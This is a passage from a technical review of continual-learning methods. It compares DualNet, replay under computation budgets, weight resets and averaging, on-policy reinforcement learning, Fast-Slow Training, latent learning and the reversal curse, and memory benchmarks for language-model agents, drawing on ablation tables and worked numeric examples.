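With Look-ahead, the classification loss scored 2.2 points less than Barlow Twins but still beat CTN, the best rival, by three. More than half of DualNet's five-point lead over CTN therefore remains without self-supervision. The choice of optimiser mattered about as much as the choice of loss, since Look-ahead added 2.2 points to Barlow Twins and 2.5 to classification. Each Look-ahead update involves several gradient steps, so some of its benefit may come from extra training.

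The 2021 preprint makes the optimiser look far more important. Barlow Twins scored only 64.2% with plain gradient descent, below classification at 67.5%, and Look-ahead added nine points to the Barlow Twins score. Pham and colleagues nevertheless wrote in the preprint that classification performed worst, and attributed this to a disagreement between the fast and slow features. Their figures support that ranking only with Look-ahead. The 2022 paper raises the plain-descent scores to 71.0% for Barlow Twins and 68.5% for classification, which puts classification last under both optimisers. It also describes a full ResNet-18 where the preprint describes a reduced one, but the other scores in this comparison are identical, so a larger network doesn't easily explain the revision. SimCLR beat classification with plain descent in both versions, so the case for self-supervision doesn't depend on the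 revised scores.

The label-free loss mainly reduced forgetting. With Look-ahead, the Barlow Twins and classification versions were almost equally accurate just after each task (74.1% and 73.9%), but the classification version then forgot 6.3 points and the Barlow Twins version only 3.9. This fits Pham and colleagues' reason for choosing self-supervision. But a single network can also train on a label-free loss, and every version in the table had both networks, so these results can't show whether the second network is necessary.

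### Removing the fast network

Pham and colleagues did test the structure in another ablation, where they removed the fast learner and trained a single ResNet-18 on both the labelled and the label-free loss.

| Test on miniImageNet | System | Final accuracy | Accuracy just after learning | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task given | Both networks | 73.2% | 74.1% | 3.9 |
| | Slow network only | 68.3% | 69.2% | 5.1 |
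| Task not given | Both networks | 36.9% | 63.5% | 28.6 |
| | Slow network only | 27.3% | 59.7% | 34.6 |

When the program had to choose among all the classes, the slow network alone did slightly worse than DER++ (28.3%), which learned only from labels. Adding the fast network raised the score by nearly ten points, which is DualNet's best evidence for having two parts.

However, the fast network also makes the system about 20% larger, according to the 2022 paper. The original paper's appendix lists no parameter counts, and the ablation doesn't include a single network enlarged by the same amount. The appendix does show that the extra network helps even when there is no sequence of tasks to forget. When Pham and colleagues trained both designs on all the tasks together, using labels alone, the two networks reached 77.6% and the single network 75.5%. Without altered images, the scores were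 75.8% and 71.2%. A general advantage of 2.1 points could account for almost half of the five-point gap seen when the system is told the task, and one of 4.6 points could account for nearly all of it. There is no matching figure for the test in which the system isn't told the task, where the gap was twice as large.

### More background training

Pham and colleagues also varied how many background steps the slow learner took between batches of labelled images. The table shows final accuracy on miniImageNet for two memory sizes, with the task identity provided.

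| Background steps per batch | 50 stored images per task | 100 stored images per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3% | 74.7% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 74.1% | 76.6% |
| 20 | 74.5% | 77.9% |

Going from one background training step to 20 raised accuracy by 2.3 points with 50 stored images per task and by 3.2 points with 100. Forgetting fell only slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5 points with 50 images and from 3.6 to 3.0 with 100. Doubling the memory helped about as much as 20 times the background training, since one step with 100 images gave 74.7% and 20 steps with 50 images gave 74.5%. With 20 steps and 100 images, DualNet reached the accuracy of the same design trained on all the tasks together.

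Even with one background step and the smaller memory, DualNet was four points ahead of CTN, so it doesn't need much background training to lead. Plain replay and DER++ made two gradient updates for each incoming batch when given the task, and three when not. The ablation doesn't show what they would have scored with 20, so it's unclear whether DualNet's rivals could use the same computation equally well.

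### Replay on an equal budget

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, gave each method the same amount of computation and let it store every past image. They justify this setup by noting that storing all of CLEAR, a dataset for continual learning, costs at most six cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100.

Their largest stream added 1,000 new classes to the 1,000 in ImageNet over 20 stages. The baseline trained for 400 steps per stage on equal numbers of images from every class seen so far, which was enough to cover only a quarter to a half of the stored images. Methods that needed extra passes through the network got fewer steps. Distillation, with an earlier version of the network as the teacher, got 267, and methods that first searched for the most useful images got 200.

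No method consistently beat the baseline. When the new classes arrived in random order, the baseline averaged 55.9% and one of the best distillation methods averaged 54.9%. On landmark photographs in upload order, the averages were 35.7% and 26.4%. The final gap on the landmarks was 11.4 points when Prabhu and colleagues cut the budget to 40 steps per stage, and 3.9 points when they raised it to 400. Distillation therefore did worse mainly because it had less time to train.

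Prabhu and colleagues did not test any two-network designs. Under the same limit on computation, DualNet would have to give up some labelled training to run its background steps. A program that can store every image also has less need to make the most of a few, which is what DualNet is for. *Continual Learning* (2023), a review of 77 conference papers, found that many methods instead assumed very little memory and that researchers gave computation limited attention.

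*Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of memory sizes on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes, with 500 training images per class.

| Method | 20 stored per class | 200 stored per class | 400 stored per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.6% | 71.6% | 75.7% |
| FOSTER | 66.2% | 73.5% | 77.3% |
| New network for each task | 46.2% | 70.0% | 78.9% |
| Weight Space Consolidation | 52.2% | 74.5% | 77.7% |

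FOSTER, which doubles the size of the model, beat plain replay by 18 points with the smallest memory but by less than two with the largest. With a large memory, it also took four to five times as long to train. Whether a complicated method seems worthwhile can therefore depend on how many images the memory holds.

Replay isn't always the best single-network method either. *Layers Matter* (2026) compares it with elastic weight consolidation, also on CIFAR-100. Replay did better on ResNets but worse on a small network that started from random weights, and both results held at every memory size from 500 to 6,200 images. On the small network, combining consolidation with a 500-image memory beat replay alone at every memory size.

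### Restoring plasticity in one network

A large memory can make new tasks harder to learn. By the tenth task in Cho and colleagues' experiment, there are 5,000 new images. With 20 stored images for each of the 90 old classes, the new images make up 74% of the data. With 400 per class, they make up only 12%, so each update mostly trains the network on old classes. With this larger memory, the continuing network had lost some plasticity and reached 75.7%, while a new network trained on the same images for each task reached 78.9%.

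Dohare and colleagues studied this loss in 2024 and proposed Continual Backprop, which resets little-used parts of a network while it trains. Cho and colleagues combine a gentler reset with averaging in Weight Space Consolidation, the last method in the table. For each new task, it works as follows:

1. The network trains for a while on the new and stored images.
2. The program scores each weight by multiplying the size of its average gradient by its average squared gradient. A weight whose gradients are 2, 2, 2 and 2 scores 2 × 4 = 8. One whose gradients are 2, −2, 2 and −2 scores 0, because they cancel out.
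3. The highest-scoring 20% of weights keep their values. The others move halfway back to where they were before the task, so a weight that went from 1.0 to 1.4 returns to 1.2.
4. Training continues, and the program keeps a running average of the weights. This average becomes the network for the next task.

In an ablation with 200 stored images per class, the full method scored 73.6%. Averaging without resets scored 72.3%, and resets without averaging scored 70.8%, slightly less than plain replay. Continual Backprop scored 70.5%. Resets helped only when combined with averaging, though ten tasks may be too few to show the full value of keeping a network plastic.

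### Learning from the model's own answers

Replay and resets are meant to limit the damage from new training. Another approach is to choose a training method that does less damage. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a new task to language models and robot-control models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy example answers. On-policy reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The two methods reached similar performance on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better.

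The KL divergence between the new model and the original on the new task determined how much the model forgot. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one style 40% of the time, correctly in a second style 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 50%. Reinforcement learning that rewards both styles might raise them to 80% and 20%. Fine-tuning on examples written only in the second style would push that style towards 100%. If it reached 100%, both models would always be right, but the KL divergence from the original would be 0.69 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy learning favours solutions close to the original model because it builds on answers the model already gives.

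This is a strong point for the single learner, since the protection needs neither a second set of weights nor a memory of old tasks. Its limit is that a model can't be rewarded for an answer it never produces, so it is unlikely to learn the name of a newly discovered species by guessing. DualNet's task of attaching given labels to new images is closer to supervised fine-tuning.

Fast-Slow Training partly answers this argument. The main method it was compared with also used on-policy reinforcement learning, but moved the model further from the original on every task except mathematics. Evolved prompts therefore seem to add some protection beyond what Shenfeld and colleagues found for on-policy reinforcement learning.

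### The reply from two learners

Supporters of two learners can also question whether the single-network repairs use a single learner. Weight Space Consolidation keeps weights that change with every batch and a running average that changes gradually, so it needs memory for two copies of the model. Look-ahead and CLS-ER rely on similar differences in update speed. If a slow average counts as a slow learner, the most successful repair supports the idea of two speeds. The remaining disagreement is whether the slow part needs its own network and training signal, as Pham and colleagues believe.

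DuoCL (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection about computation more directly. The paper tests image classifiers on a stream of images that keep arriving during training, so a method that needs three times the available computation can train on only one batch in three. DuoCL has a fast path that learns from every batch and a slow path that learns from as many recent images as the available computation allows.

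The fast path trains a classifier without gradient descent. For each image, it adds to two running totals, one built from the products of the image's features with each other and one from their products with the correct label. With a single feature *f* and a label *y* of 1 for a bus and 0 for anything else, the classifier's weight is

*w* = sum of *f* × *y* / (sum of *f*² + λ)

where λ is a small constant. If two buses have features of 1 and 2 and a lorry has a feature of 1, the totals are 3 and 6, and *w* is about 0.5. The images could arrive in any order and the totals would be the same, so new images don't erase the contribution of old ones.

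That holds only while the features stay the same, but the slow path changes them when it trains the network that produces them. DuoCL therefore compares the features of some recent images before and after each change and converts the totals to match. If the feature doubles for every image, the totals become 6 and 24 and *w* becomes 0.25, so the classifier gives each image the same score as before. In practice the change is less regular, so the conversion is approximate.

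Across four datasets and three budgets, DuoCL was on average 9.67 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method that used gradient descent. This shows that a fast and a slow path can fit into a fixed budget. It is weaker evidence that both are necessary, because much of the advantage could come from the fast classifier. In a more informative comparison, with a fast classifier on frozen features, the slow path added at most 4.00 points on CIFAR-C, a set of images with blur, noise and other damage. The main score also measures accuracy on each batch as it arrives, which rewards adaptation more than memory of old tasks.

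### A comparison that would decide the matter

A fair test would compare three systems. The first is a single network with replay, the label-free loss and Look-ahead, enlarged until it has as many weights as DualNet. The second adds a slowly changing average of that network's weights. The third is DualNet. All three would get the same stored images, image alterations, tuning effort and total computation, including background steps. The experimenters would vary the memory from about 2% to 80% of past images, use several task orders, and report learning and forgetting separately.

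If the enlarged network matches DualNet, size explains the ablation result. If it falls short but the averaged version matches DualNet, a difference in speed is enough and the slow part doesn't need its own network. If DualNet beats both, the experimenters should also train all three on every task at once. If its lead is the same there, that would mean DualNet is simply a better classifier, but a larger lead on the stream of tasks would be evidence that two separate learners help with continual learning. The test without the task's identity matters most, because removing the fast network lowered the score there by nearly ten points.

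For language models, a fair comparison would give the single learner the same outside help and the same computation. During reinforcement learning, a control for Fast-Slow Training would receive GPT-5.2's comments on its failed attempts and retry those problems. It would then be tested without an evolved prompt.

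## What the designs show about generalisation

Even a fair comparison between one learner and two would leave open what the winner is better at. Researchers who write that a design generalises may mean any of four things:

| What improves | Example | Designs with a test of it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new examples of a known task | Recognising a new photograph of a bus | Expert Iteration, DualNet, Fast-Slow Training |
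| The starting point on a new task | A robot's first estimates after the post room moves | Permanent and transient values, FAME |
| The speed of learning a new task | Finding the better arm of a new bandit in a few pulls | Meta-reinforcement learning, FAME |
| Performance on a kind of problem that training never included | A model trained on mathematics predicting what a program returns | Fast-Slow Training |

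A design can do well on one of these and not on another. Permanent values give Anand and Precup's agent a better start on average, but don't make it learn faster from there. A meta-trained network can only guess on its first pull of a new two-armed bandit, but it soon finds the better arm if the bandit resembles those it trained on. FAME's measure of forward transfer doesn't distinguish a better start from faster learning, because either can produce a good score.

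The evidence that Expert Iteration and DualNet generalise mostly concerns new examples of familiar tasks. The Expert Iteration agent met positions it had not trained on, but only in Hex. DualNet classified new photographs of things it had already learned to recognise. In one CTrL stream, earlier learning helped DualNet with a later task, but that task was a variation of the first one.

### Fast-Slow Training on other subjects

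Tiwari and colleagues tested each model on subjects it had not been trained on. For each of their three main tasks, they compared the final model from reinforcement learning (RL) alone with the Fast-Slow Training (FST) model at the point in training where it matched RL's best score. They removed the evolved prompts, so the test measured only what the models had learned in their weights.

Average accuracy on the other tests was about the same for both methods. FST generalised as well after fewer training steps, but it did not clearly generalise better. Some of the tests were also harder versions of the training task, which require less generalisation than a change of subject.

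FST's weights showed no clear advantage here, though they should have if keeping task details out of the weights leaves them more general. On two of the three tasks they had also stayed closer to the original model, and that made no clear difference either.

The test may have disadvantaged FST, though, because its weights and prompts adapt to each other. After 650 steps on CodeIO, FST's weights scored 43.1% with their evolved prompt and only 25.1% without it, while RL's weights scored 38.1% without one. On HoVer-hard, the trained weights scored 11.6% with the original prompt and 21.2% with the evolved prompt, while the untrained weights scored 10.6% with the evolved prompt. A prompt about giving the exact titles of Wikipedia articles would be little use in physics, but an FST system in a new subject would normally search for a new prompt. A fairer test would give both models a short prompt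 search in each subject.

Tiwari and colleagues also trained some models a second time, using RL alone on a new task. A model previously trained on mathematics with FST learned HoVer-hard about as well as the original model did. The earlier training neither hindered learning on the new task nor made it faster.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to move the benefit of a prompt into the weights by training the model to imitate, without the prompt, the answers it gave with the prompt. On HoVer, this did better than the prompt alone but much worse than FST. CLS theory assumes that this kind of transfer from the fast part to the slow part is good for the slow part, but according to a more recent theory it can do harm.

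### When transfer harms the slow learner

*Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the designers of FAME) starts from the fact that experience contains coincidences as well as regularities. A slow learner that reproduces every memory exactly has to learn both.

Suppose a delivery robot is learning to predict how long its trips take. Each corridor takes 2 minutes and each door 1 minute, so a trip with ten corridors and ten doors should take 30 minutes, and one with ten corridors and nine doors should take 29. But someone blocks the robot's way on the first trip, which takes 31 minutes, and the second goes unusually well and takes 28. To remember both times exactly, the robot must learn values of 0.1 minutes per corridor and 3 minutes per door. It then predicts that ten corridors without doors will take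 1 minute instead of 20.

If the robot starts from zero and learns in small steps, it first reaches about 1.55 minutes per corridor and 1.48 per door. These values fit both records to within a minute and predict 15.5 minutes for the trip without doors, so the robot would do much better to stop there. If the records had been accurate, at 30 and 29 minutes, the robot would have passed through almost the same values, but further training would have led it to the correct ones. How much the slow learner should learn from the memories therefore depends on how reliable they are.

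The theory describes this with three simple networks. A "teacher" stands for the environment and produces examples by the rule

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + noise

A "notebook" represents the hippocampus and stores each example immediately. A "student" represents the neocortex and learns the weights gradually as the notebook replays the examples. In the main simulations, the student had 100 weights to learn and the notebook held 100 examples.

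Without noise, more replay always improved the student's predictions for new inputs. When the variance of the signal was four times that of the noise, replay improved the predictions for a while and then made them worse. When the variance of the noise was 20 times that of the signal, any replay made them worse. The notebook could recall the stored examples accurately in every case.

Sun, Advani and colleagues propose that the brain transfers a memory to the neocortex only as far as this improves prediction, and leaves the rest in the hippocampus. In their example, a girl spends a day at a lake with her father. Her neocortex should learn that birds fly and that fresh strawberries are sweet. It should not learn that her father's shirt was the colour of the strawberries, though she may remember that as part of the day. An arbitrary fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, can still be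 worth transferring as long as it reliably stays true.

A machine could apply the same principle by keeping some memories out of training and stopping training when its predictions for them start to get worse. In the simulations, holding back 10% to 20% of memories worked well. Google Research's sleep framework has a similar check, which rewards only the dreams that improve a test score. Without such a check, a program that replays the most surprising events could end up concentrating on noise. The proposal by Kumaran and colleagues that replay favours surprising events carries this risk, because a surprising event may be an important exception or an accident.

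McClelland said the new work "addresses aspects of generalization" his group had not considered in the 1990s, according to Nautilus. The original simulations used noise-free facts, so they could not reveal the problem.

The harm may be easier to repair in larger networks than the simple model suggests. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) examines networks that had memorised wrong labels. Their internal features often still separated the classes better than their answers did. Replacing the final layer's weights with ones calculated from those features usually improved accuracy on new examples without more training. In those networks, much of the damage was in how the final layer used the features.

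### Facts that a model has learned but cannot use

A memory left in the fast store can still help an agent generalise, because the agent can consult it later for a new purpose. Rats do something similar. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty ignores the food and water it passes in a maze, but when it is hungry later, it runs straight to the food. Edward Tolman and others called this latent learning, which means picking up information that has no use in the current task but may be useful later.

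*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that neural networks mostly fail to do this through their weights. A language model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Who did Plato teach?" but often not "Who taught Aristotle?", a failure known as the reversal curse. The weights have stored the fact in a form that suits questions that follow the order of the training sentence. If that sentence is in the model's context, the model easily answers both questions.

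They tested this on four kinds of task, using networks trained from scratch:

| Task | What training included | What the test required | Weights alone | With retrieved episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | The full definition of each code, but no exercises using some of its symbols | Encoding a message in those symbols | Almost always failed | Did very well |
| Reversals | Facts about 1,000 invented entities, with 200 of them in one direction only | Stating those 200 in the other direction | Almost always failed | Did very well |
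| Semantic structure | Documents about 1,100 related entities | Reversals and two-step inferences | Did fairly well when similar entities gave clues, worse otherwise | Did somewhat better, mainly without the clues |
| Mazes | Routes to 15 of the 20 objects in each maze | Finding the other five | Did poorly | Did better, but much worse than with familiar goals |

The codebook test shows most clearly that the network could not always combine abilities it had. It could recite a code's definition from memory, and it could encode the unused symbols when the definition was in its context, but it could not encode them when the definition was only in its weights.

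In the retrieval tests, the program placed a few past episodes in the network's context during both training and testing. At least one was relevant, and in most tasks the rest were random distractions. Neither retrieving only irrelevant episodes nor training on larger batches helped much, so the improvement came from the content of the relevant episodes.

Ordinary networks sometimes seem to work without a memory because of the clues in the semantic test. If every other bird in the data has wings, a network can predict that eagles have wings without being given that statement. Rumelhart's network used the same overlap between patterns to answer questions about sparrows. This method fails when the answer is specific to one entity.

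The main weakness of the evidence is that the experimenters chose the relevant episodes. Lampinen and colleagues call this "oracle" retrieval and acknowledge that it avoids the difficult problem of finding the right memory among many. The results therefore show how much retrieval could help if the search were perfect.

### Reasoning in place of retrieval

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 paper, found the same failure in a much larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and partly repaired it without a separate memory. The researchers first trained the model on documents about invented categories, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to write out relevant facts before answering. Two of the three also worked on the 2025 paper, so this is not an independent replication.

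The training helped most when the answer followed from two or more facts. If the documents stated that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, for example, the model could recall both and conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. On these questions, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its context. It also kept this ability on a second set of facts not used in the reinforcement learning. The usual alternative, which adds worked-out implications to the training data, gave no benefit on the second set.

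Pure reversals were harder. In one test, the model learned to describe fictional celebrities from their names, then had to name them from their descriptions. Ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts. The reasoning model sometimes succeeded by listing names it could remember and checking each one. When looking for a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it rejected candidates such as an architect, a hoverboard racer and the first person on Mars. This method works only if the model recalls both the right name and its description correctly, so it seldom succeeded on a single attempt. A model with the descriptions in its context did much better.

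This counts against the view that latent learning requires an episodic store, since slow deliberation provided some of the same benefit. But it did so by copying facts from the weights into the context, where the model can use them more flexibly. The model still needs text in its context as a fast memory, but it now writes that text itself.

Two other papers from 2026 help explain why the reversal curse is so hard to overcome. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* analyses a simplified model trained only on forward facts, and proves that the weights needed for the reverse direction stay at zero. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studies training methods that do overcome the curse, such as having the model fill in hidden words. These worked only if training made the model predict the entity it would later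 have to name. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions separately rather than as a single fact it could use both ways.

### When a fast memory does more than recall

A fast memory can store a great deal without improving generalisation. In *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs*, Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyse language models that store each episode in its own small set of added weights, and show that the number of weights needed per link in a sequence does not grow with the sequence's length. This makes storage efficient, but the theory concerns how well the model reproduces what it has seen. The memory in Ritter and colleagues' agent also serves only for recall, since it helps the agent with bandits it has met before but not with new ones.

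Sun, Advani and colleagues compared a slow learner, the student, that replayed examples from a fast memory, the notebook, with a student that trained on each example only once. Replay helped the student generalise most when the examples were fairly reliable and there were about as many of them as the student had weights. It helped less when the examples were so few or so noisy that there was little to learn from replaying them, or so numerous that the student could learn directly from experience. Unlimited replay of noisy examples also did the most harm at the intermediate amount of data, so the memory is most valuable where selective transfer matters most. The notebook alone predicted badly throughout, because a new situation described by many numbers is rarely close to any stored one.

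How much an agent gains from consulting its memory as it acts depends on whether the new question differs from the one it was working on when it stored the episode. Lampinen and colleagues point out that if a retrieved document contains the answer word for word, training the weights on that document might have worked equally well. Retrieval adds more when the agent has to draw a new conclusion from the document, but the agent must already have learned that skill in its weights. In one version of the reversal experiment, the network trained with retrieval but never saw a fact and its reverse in the same document. It then answered only about 12% of the held-out reversals correctly, even with the right episode in its context. In the codebook test, without similar practice, it got about 6% right.

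## Whether the designs keep learning without forgetting

A test of continual learning can measure retention, new learning or both. The papers on DualNet, permanent and transient values, FAME and Fast-Slow Training (FST) all present their methods as progress on continual learning, but their test conditions differ greatly.

| Design | Tasks in a sequence | What the program knows about the tasks | Past data it stores | What the tests measured |
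|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualNet | 17 on miniImageNet, 10 on CORE50 | When each task ends, and in some tests which task an image belongs to | 50 images per task or 100 per class | Retention and new learning |
| Permanent and transient values (2023) | 5 to 14, many of them repeats | When the task changes in the simpler tests, nothing in JellyBeanWorld and MinAtar | States visited since the last permanent update | Both when predicting values, only the current task in the larger tests |
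| FAME | 7 or 10 | When each task starts and ends | 1–2% of each task's data | Retention and new learning |
| FST | 2, 3 or 6 | Nothing | No old examples, only the current prompts | New learning in every test, retention only with three tasks |

FAME needs a signal each time the task switches. It also saves records from the last steps of each task, which requires either knowing in advance when the task will end or keeping a rolling record of recent steps. Sun and colleagues assume that all tasks share the same states and actions, and they leave unsignaled switches to future work.

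In one of their 2026 image experiments, Anand and Precup tested whether a signal is necessary. Agents trained on one task for 250,000 steps and then had 50,000 steps to adapt to another. Three rival methods used the signal, and two of them used it to reset part or all of their network. The permanent and transient agent received no signal and still adapted faster than all three. The experiment did not measure what the agent remembered of the first task.

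### Fast-Slow Training on a sequence of tasks

Tiwari and colleagues first tested FST on pairs of tasks. They trained one model with FST and another with reinforcement learning (RL) alone, on either mathematics or physics. They then took both models at the same training step and trained them for 400 steps on HoVer-hard, the fact-checking task. This second round used ordinary RL for both, so the test measured how well the weights could still learn.

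After training on mathematics, the RL model fell to about 0% on HoVer-hard within 40 steps and stayed there, while the FST model learned nearly as well as the original model. After training on physics, the FST model reached 24.2% and was still improving, while the RL model reached 19.9%.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to FST's smaller drift from the original model. That doesn't easily explain the mathematics result, because mathematics was the one task where both methods drifted equally at equal accuracy. A model that scores 0% can also stay there, because RL needs some successes to learn from, so a modest initial disadvantage could have become a complete failure. The physics result, where both models learned, is probably a better guide to the usual size of the benefit.

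The next test was a single 600-step run that switched tasks every 200 steps, from HoVer to CodeIO (predicting a program's output) to physics questions. Both methods learned HoVer. On CodeIO, RL rose from 18.5% to a peak of only 21.1%, while FST finished the stage at 39.8%. FST was close to its best CodeIO score after about 80 steps. RL then partly recovered on physics.

Tiwari and colleagues also ran three modified forms of RL on the same sequence. The table shows accuracy on CodeIO after all 600 steps.

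| Method | CodeIO |
|---|---|
| RL alone | 20.4% |
| RL with 20% of each batch replayed from earlier tasks | 19.1% |
| RL with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model | 20.2% |
| RL with a prompt from GEPA, optimised once at the start of each task | 34.2% |
| FST | 40.6% |

All five methods ended with 44% to 46% on HoVer, so the experiment gives no evidence that FST forgets less. There was also too little forgetting to test whether FST prevents it better than replay. FST's 7.4-point lead over RL in average accuracy across the three tasks came mostly from learning the second task better, which accounts for about 6.7 of those points.

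A prompt optimised once per task closed about two-thirds of the gap on CodeIO. This method had an advantage over FST because it used the task boundary to time its search. When the model was trained on CodeIO alone, optimising a prompt once before RL gave 41.5%, almost the same as RL alone (41.4%). A good prompt therefore seems to matter more when the model has already been trained on another task.

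The KL penalty's failure is harder to reconcile with the idea that FST learns well because its weights drift less. But Tiwari and colleagues report only one penalty strength, which may have been too weak to make a difference.

They then reversed the order, starting with physics and ending with HoVer. These are the final scores:

| Method | Physics | CodeIO | HoVer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
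| RL alone | 73.6% | 23.8% | 49.0% | 48.8% |
| FST | 76.6% | 37.1% | 45.6% | 53.1% |

RL again stalled on CodeIO, but it did better than FST on HoVer, the last task. So training on two earlier tasks had not left RL generally unable to learn.

The longest sequence had six small reasoning tasks, such as converting numbers between bases and spelling words backwards, with 100 steps for each. Qwen3-4B learned all six with either FST or RL. FST beat RL by 20 points on leg counting (99.9% against about 80%) and by four to six points on two other tasks. On the remaining three, the methods were within two points of each other. FST's average lead was 4.5 points, 3.3 of which came from leg counting. The test measured accuracy only on the current task, so it doesn't show whether the model forgot earlier ones.

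FST also has no procedure for saving a finished task's prompts, since each search keeps the prompts that work on the current problems. If an old task returned, the weights might still work well for it, but FST might have to search for a suitable prompt again.

### Gradual change and full memories

A design that resets part of its value estimate is well suited to a clean switch between tasks. Suppose a delivery robot's permanent estimate for a corridor is 5, the true value is 10, and the transient part adds the missing 5. The robot updates its permanent estimate to 5.5 and resets the transient part to zero. If the post room then moves and the corridor's value drops to 0, the robot's error is 5.5, while an ordinary learner that still estimates 10 has an error of 10.

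If wheel wear instead lowers the value to 9.5, the robot's error is 4 and the ordinary learner's is 0.5, because the robot's reset discarded a correction that was still almost right.

The version for hidden switches can avoid this by shrinking the transient part instead of resetting it. If the robot multiplies the transient value by λ = 0.9, it keeps 4.5 of the 5, and the total is 5.5 + 4.5 = 10. Its error is 0.5 after the gradual change but 10 after the sudden one. Because λ should be high for gradual change and low for sudden change, an agent that doesn't know which to expect has to compromise.

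In Anand and Precup's 2023 grid experiment, the best λ also depended on how often the permanent part was updated. Frequent updates worked better with a high λ, while rare ones allowed more of the transient part to fade. Performance was otherwise fairly insensitive to the update interval, even when it was much shorter or longer than a task. However, the tasks changed abruptly, every 50 episodes. Their 2023 theory likewise covers only environments that stay stable between changes, and they name the continuous wear of robot parts as a problem for future work.

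Gradual change is a more basic problem for FAME, which has to decide when to try its three starting points and when to merge what it has learned. FST searches for prompts every six steps, so it can respond without a signal that the task has changed. That schedule gave it about 33 searches during each 200-step task, but if the task changed every two steps, a single set of prompts would have to serve three tasks.

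Slow losses can also be hard to notice in short sequences. Suppose an agent loses 2% of its remaining performance on an old task each time it merges new knowledge. After seven merges, it would still have 87% of its original performance, which might look like successful retention, but after 100 it would have only 13%.

A limit on memory makes this worse. If 100 tasks shared FAME's MinAtar buffer equally, it would hold 1,000 records of each task instead of 12,000, and FAME forgets more when it stores fewer records. DualNet's memory grew with the number of tasks or classes, but if the total were fixed, each new task would leave less room for the others.

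Anand and Precup's 2026 agent works within a fixed limit because its transient table replaces old observations once a bin is full. An old observation can last a long time if newer ones are different enough to fall into other bins, but a stream of similar observations will push it out. The agent then keeps what it learned from that observation only if the permanent network has already learned it.

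### Long streams for language-model agents

Three benchmarks from 2026 test language-model agents on longer sequences. The agents have frozen weights and learn by keeping text from earlier work, such as past attempts, notes or instructions for a skill. The benchmarks therefore test how well a separate memory works, but not designs such as FST that also update the weights.

#### Measuring what memory adds

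Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each agent twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh each time. They calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%. This measure separates learning from ability, since a strong model could score well on every problem without learning from the others.

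In one of the six tasks, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It scores higher when it uses fewer queries, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

The simplest method keeps the whole history in the model's context. Asawa and colleagues compared it with a notepad that the model rewrites as it works, with Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and with ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons. The table shows the average gain.

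| Model | Whole history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history in the context works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, it clearly beat the notepad, and ACE cost more than three times as much per run for less than half the gain. But Mem0 had the same gain as the whole history, though its overall score was lower, and Gemini gained slightly more with the notepad. The sequences also contained only tens of problems, and a memory system is more useful once the history no longer fits in the context.

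The methods also differed in stability and plasticity. Asawa and colleagues measured stability by the gain on the first problem after the environment changed, before the agent had any feedback on the new conditions, and plasticity by the gain on later problems. Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable combination but adapted less well. Keeping the whole history generally produced more plasticity, but with GPT-5.4 it produced almost no stability. Agents often held on to early mistakes despite negative feedback, so a lasting memory can preserve errors as well as knowledge.

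#### Forgetting with frozen weights

In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on sequences that each included 100 tasks in programming or in using software tools. They first estimated which tasks help or interfere with each other by showing three language models one task as an example and checking whether the models did better or worse on another. They then built some sequences mainly from tasks that should help with a chosen test task, and others mainly from tasks that should interfere with it. The test task came up every 6 to 12 tasks, and the agents stored nothing from it.

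All eight agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and many did worse than the same model with no memory. The best form of memory depended on the kind of task. AutoSkill, which turns experience into reusable skills, raised the average programming score from 70.2% to 73.9% in the helpful sequences but slightly lowered the tool-use score. Clin, which stores rules about cause and effect, raised the tool-use score from 42.8% to 46.3% but lowered the programming score.

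The agents also forgot, although their weights never changed. One agent, which simply retrieved its most similar past attempts, was tested on programming sequences made mostly of interfering tasks. Compared with its score on the test task after a short warm-up, its later scores included drops averaging 18.1 points and rises averaging 3.1 points. Chance variation adds to both figures but is unlikely to explain the 15-point difference between them. Presumably the newer records misled the agent or displaced more useful ones.

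Yang and colleagues used a filter that determines which memories to use for each new task and whether to present them in full or as general lessons. The filter reduced this forgetting in all the settings they tested and improved transfer to new tasks in most of those settings.

In a preliminary study, reordering the same tasks could change which agent performed best. DualNet's main results come from one task order, so they may also depend on that order.

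#### A stream of 600 assignments

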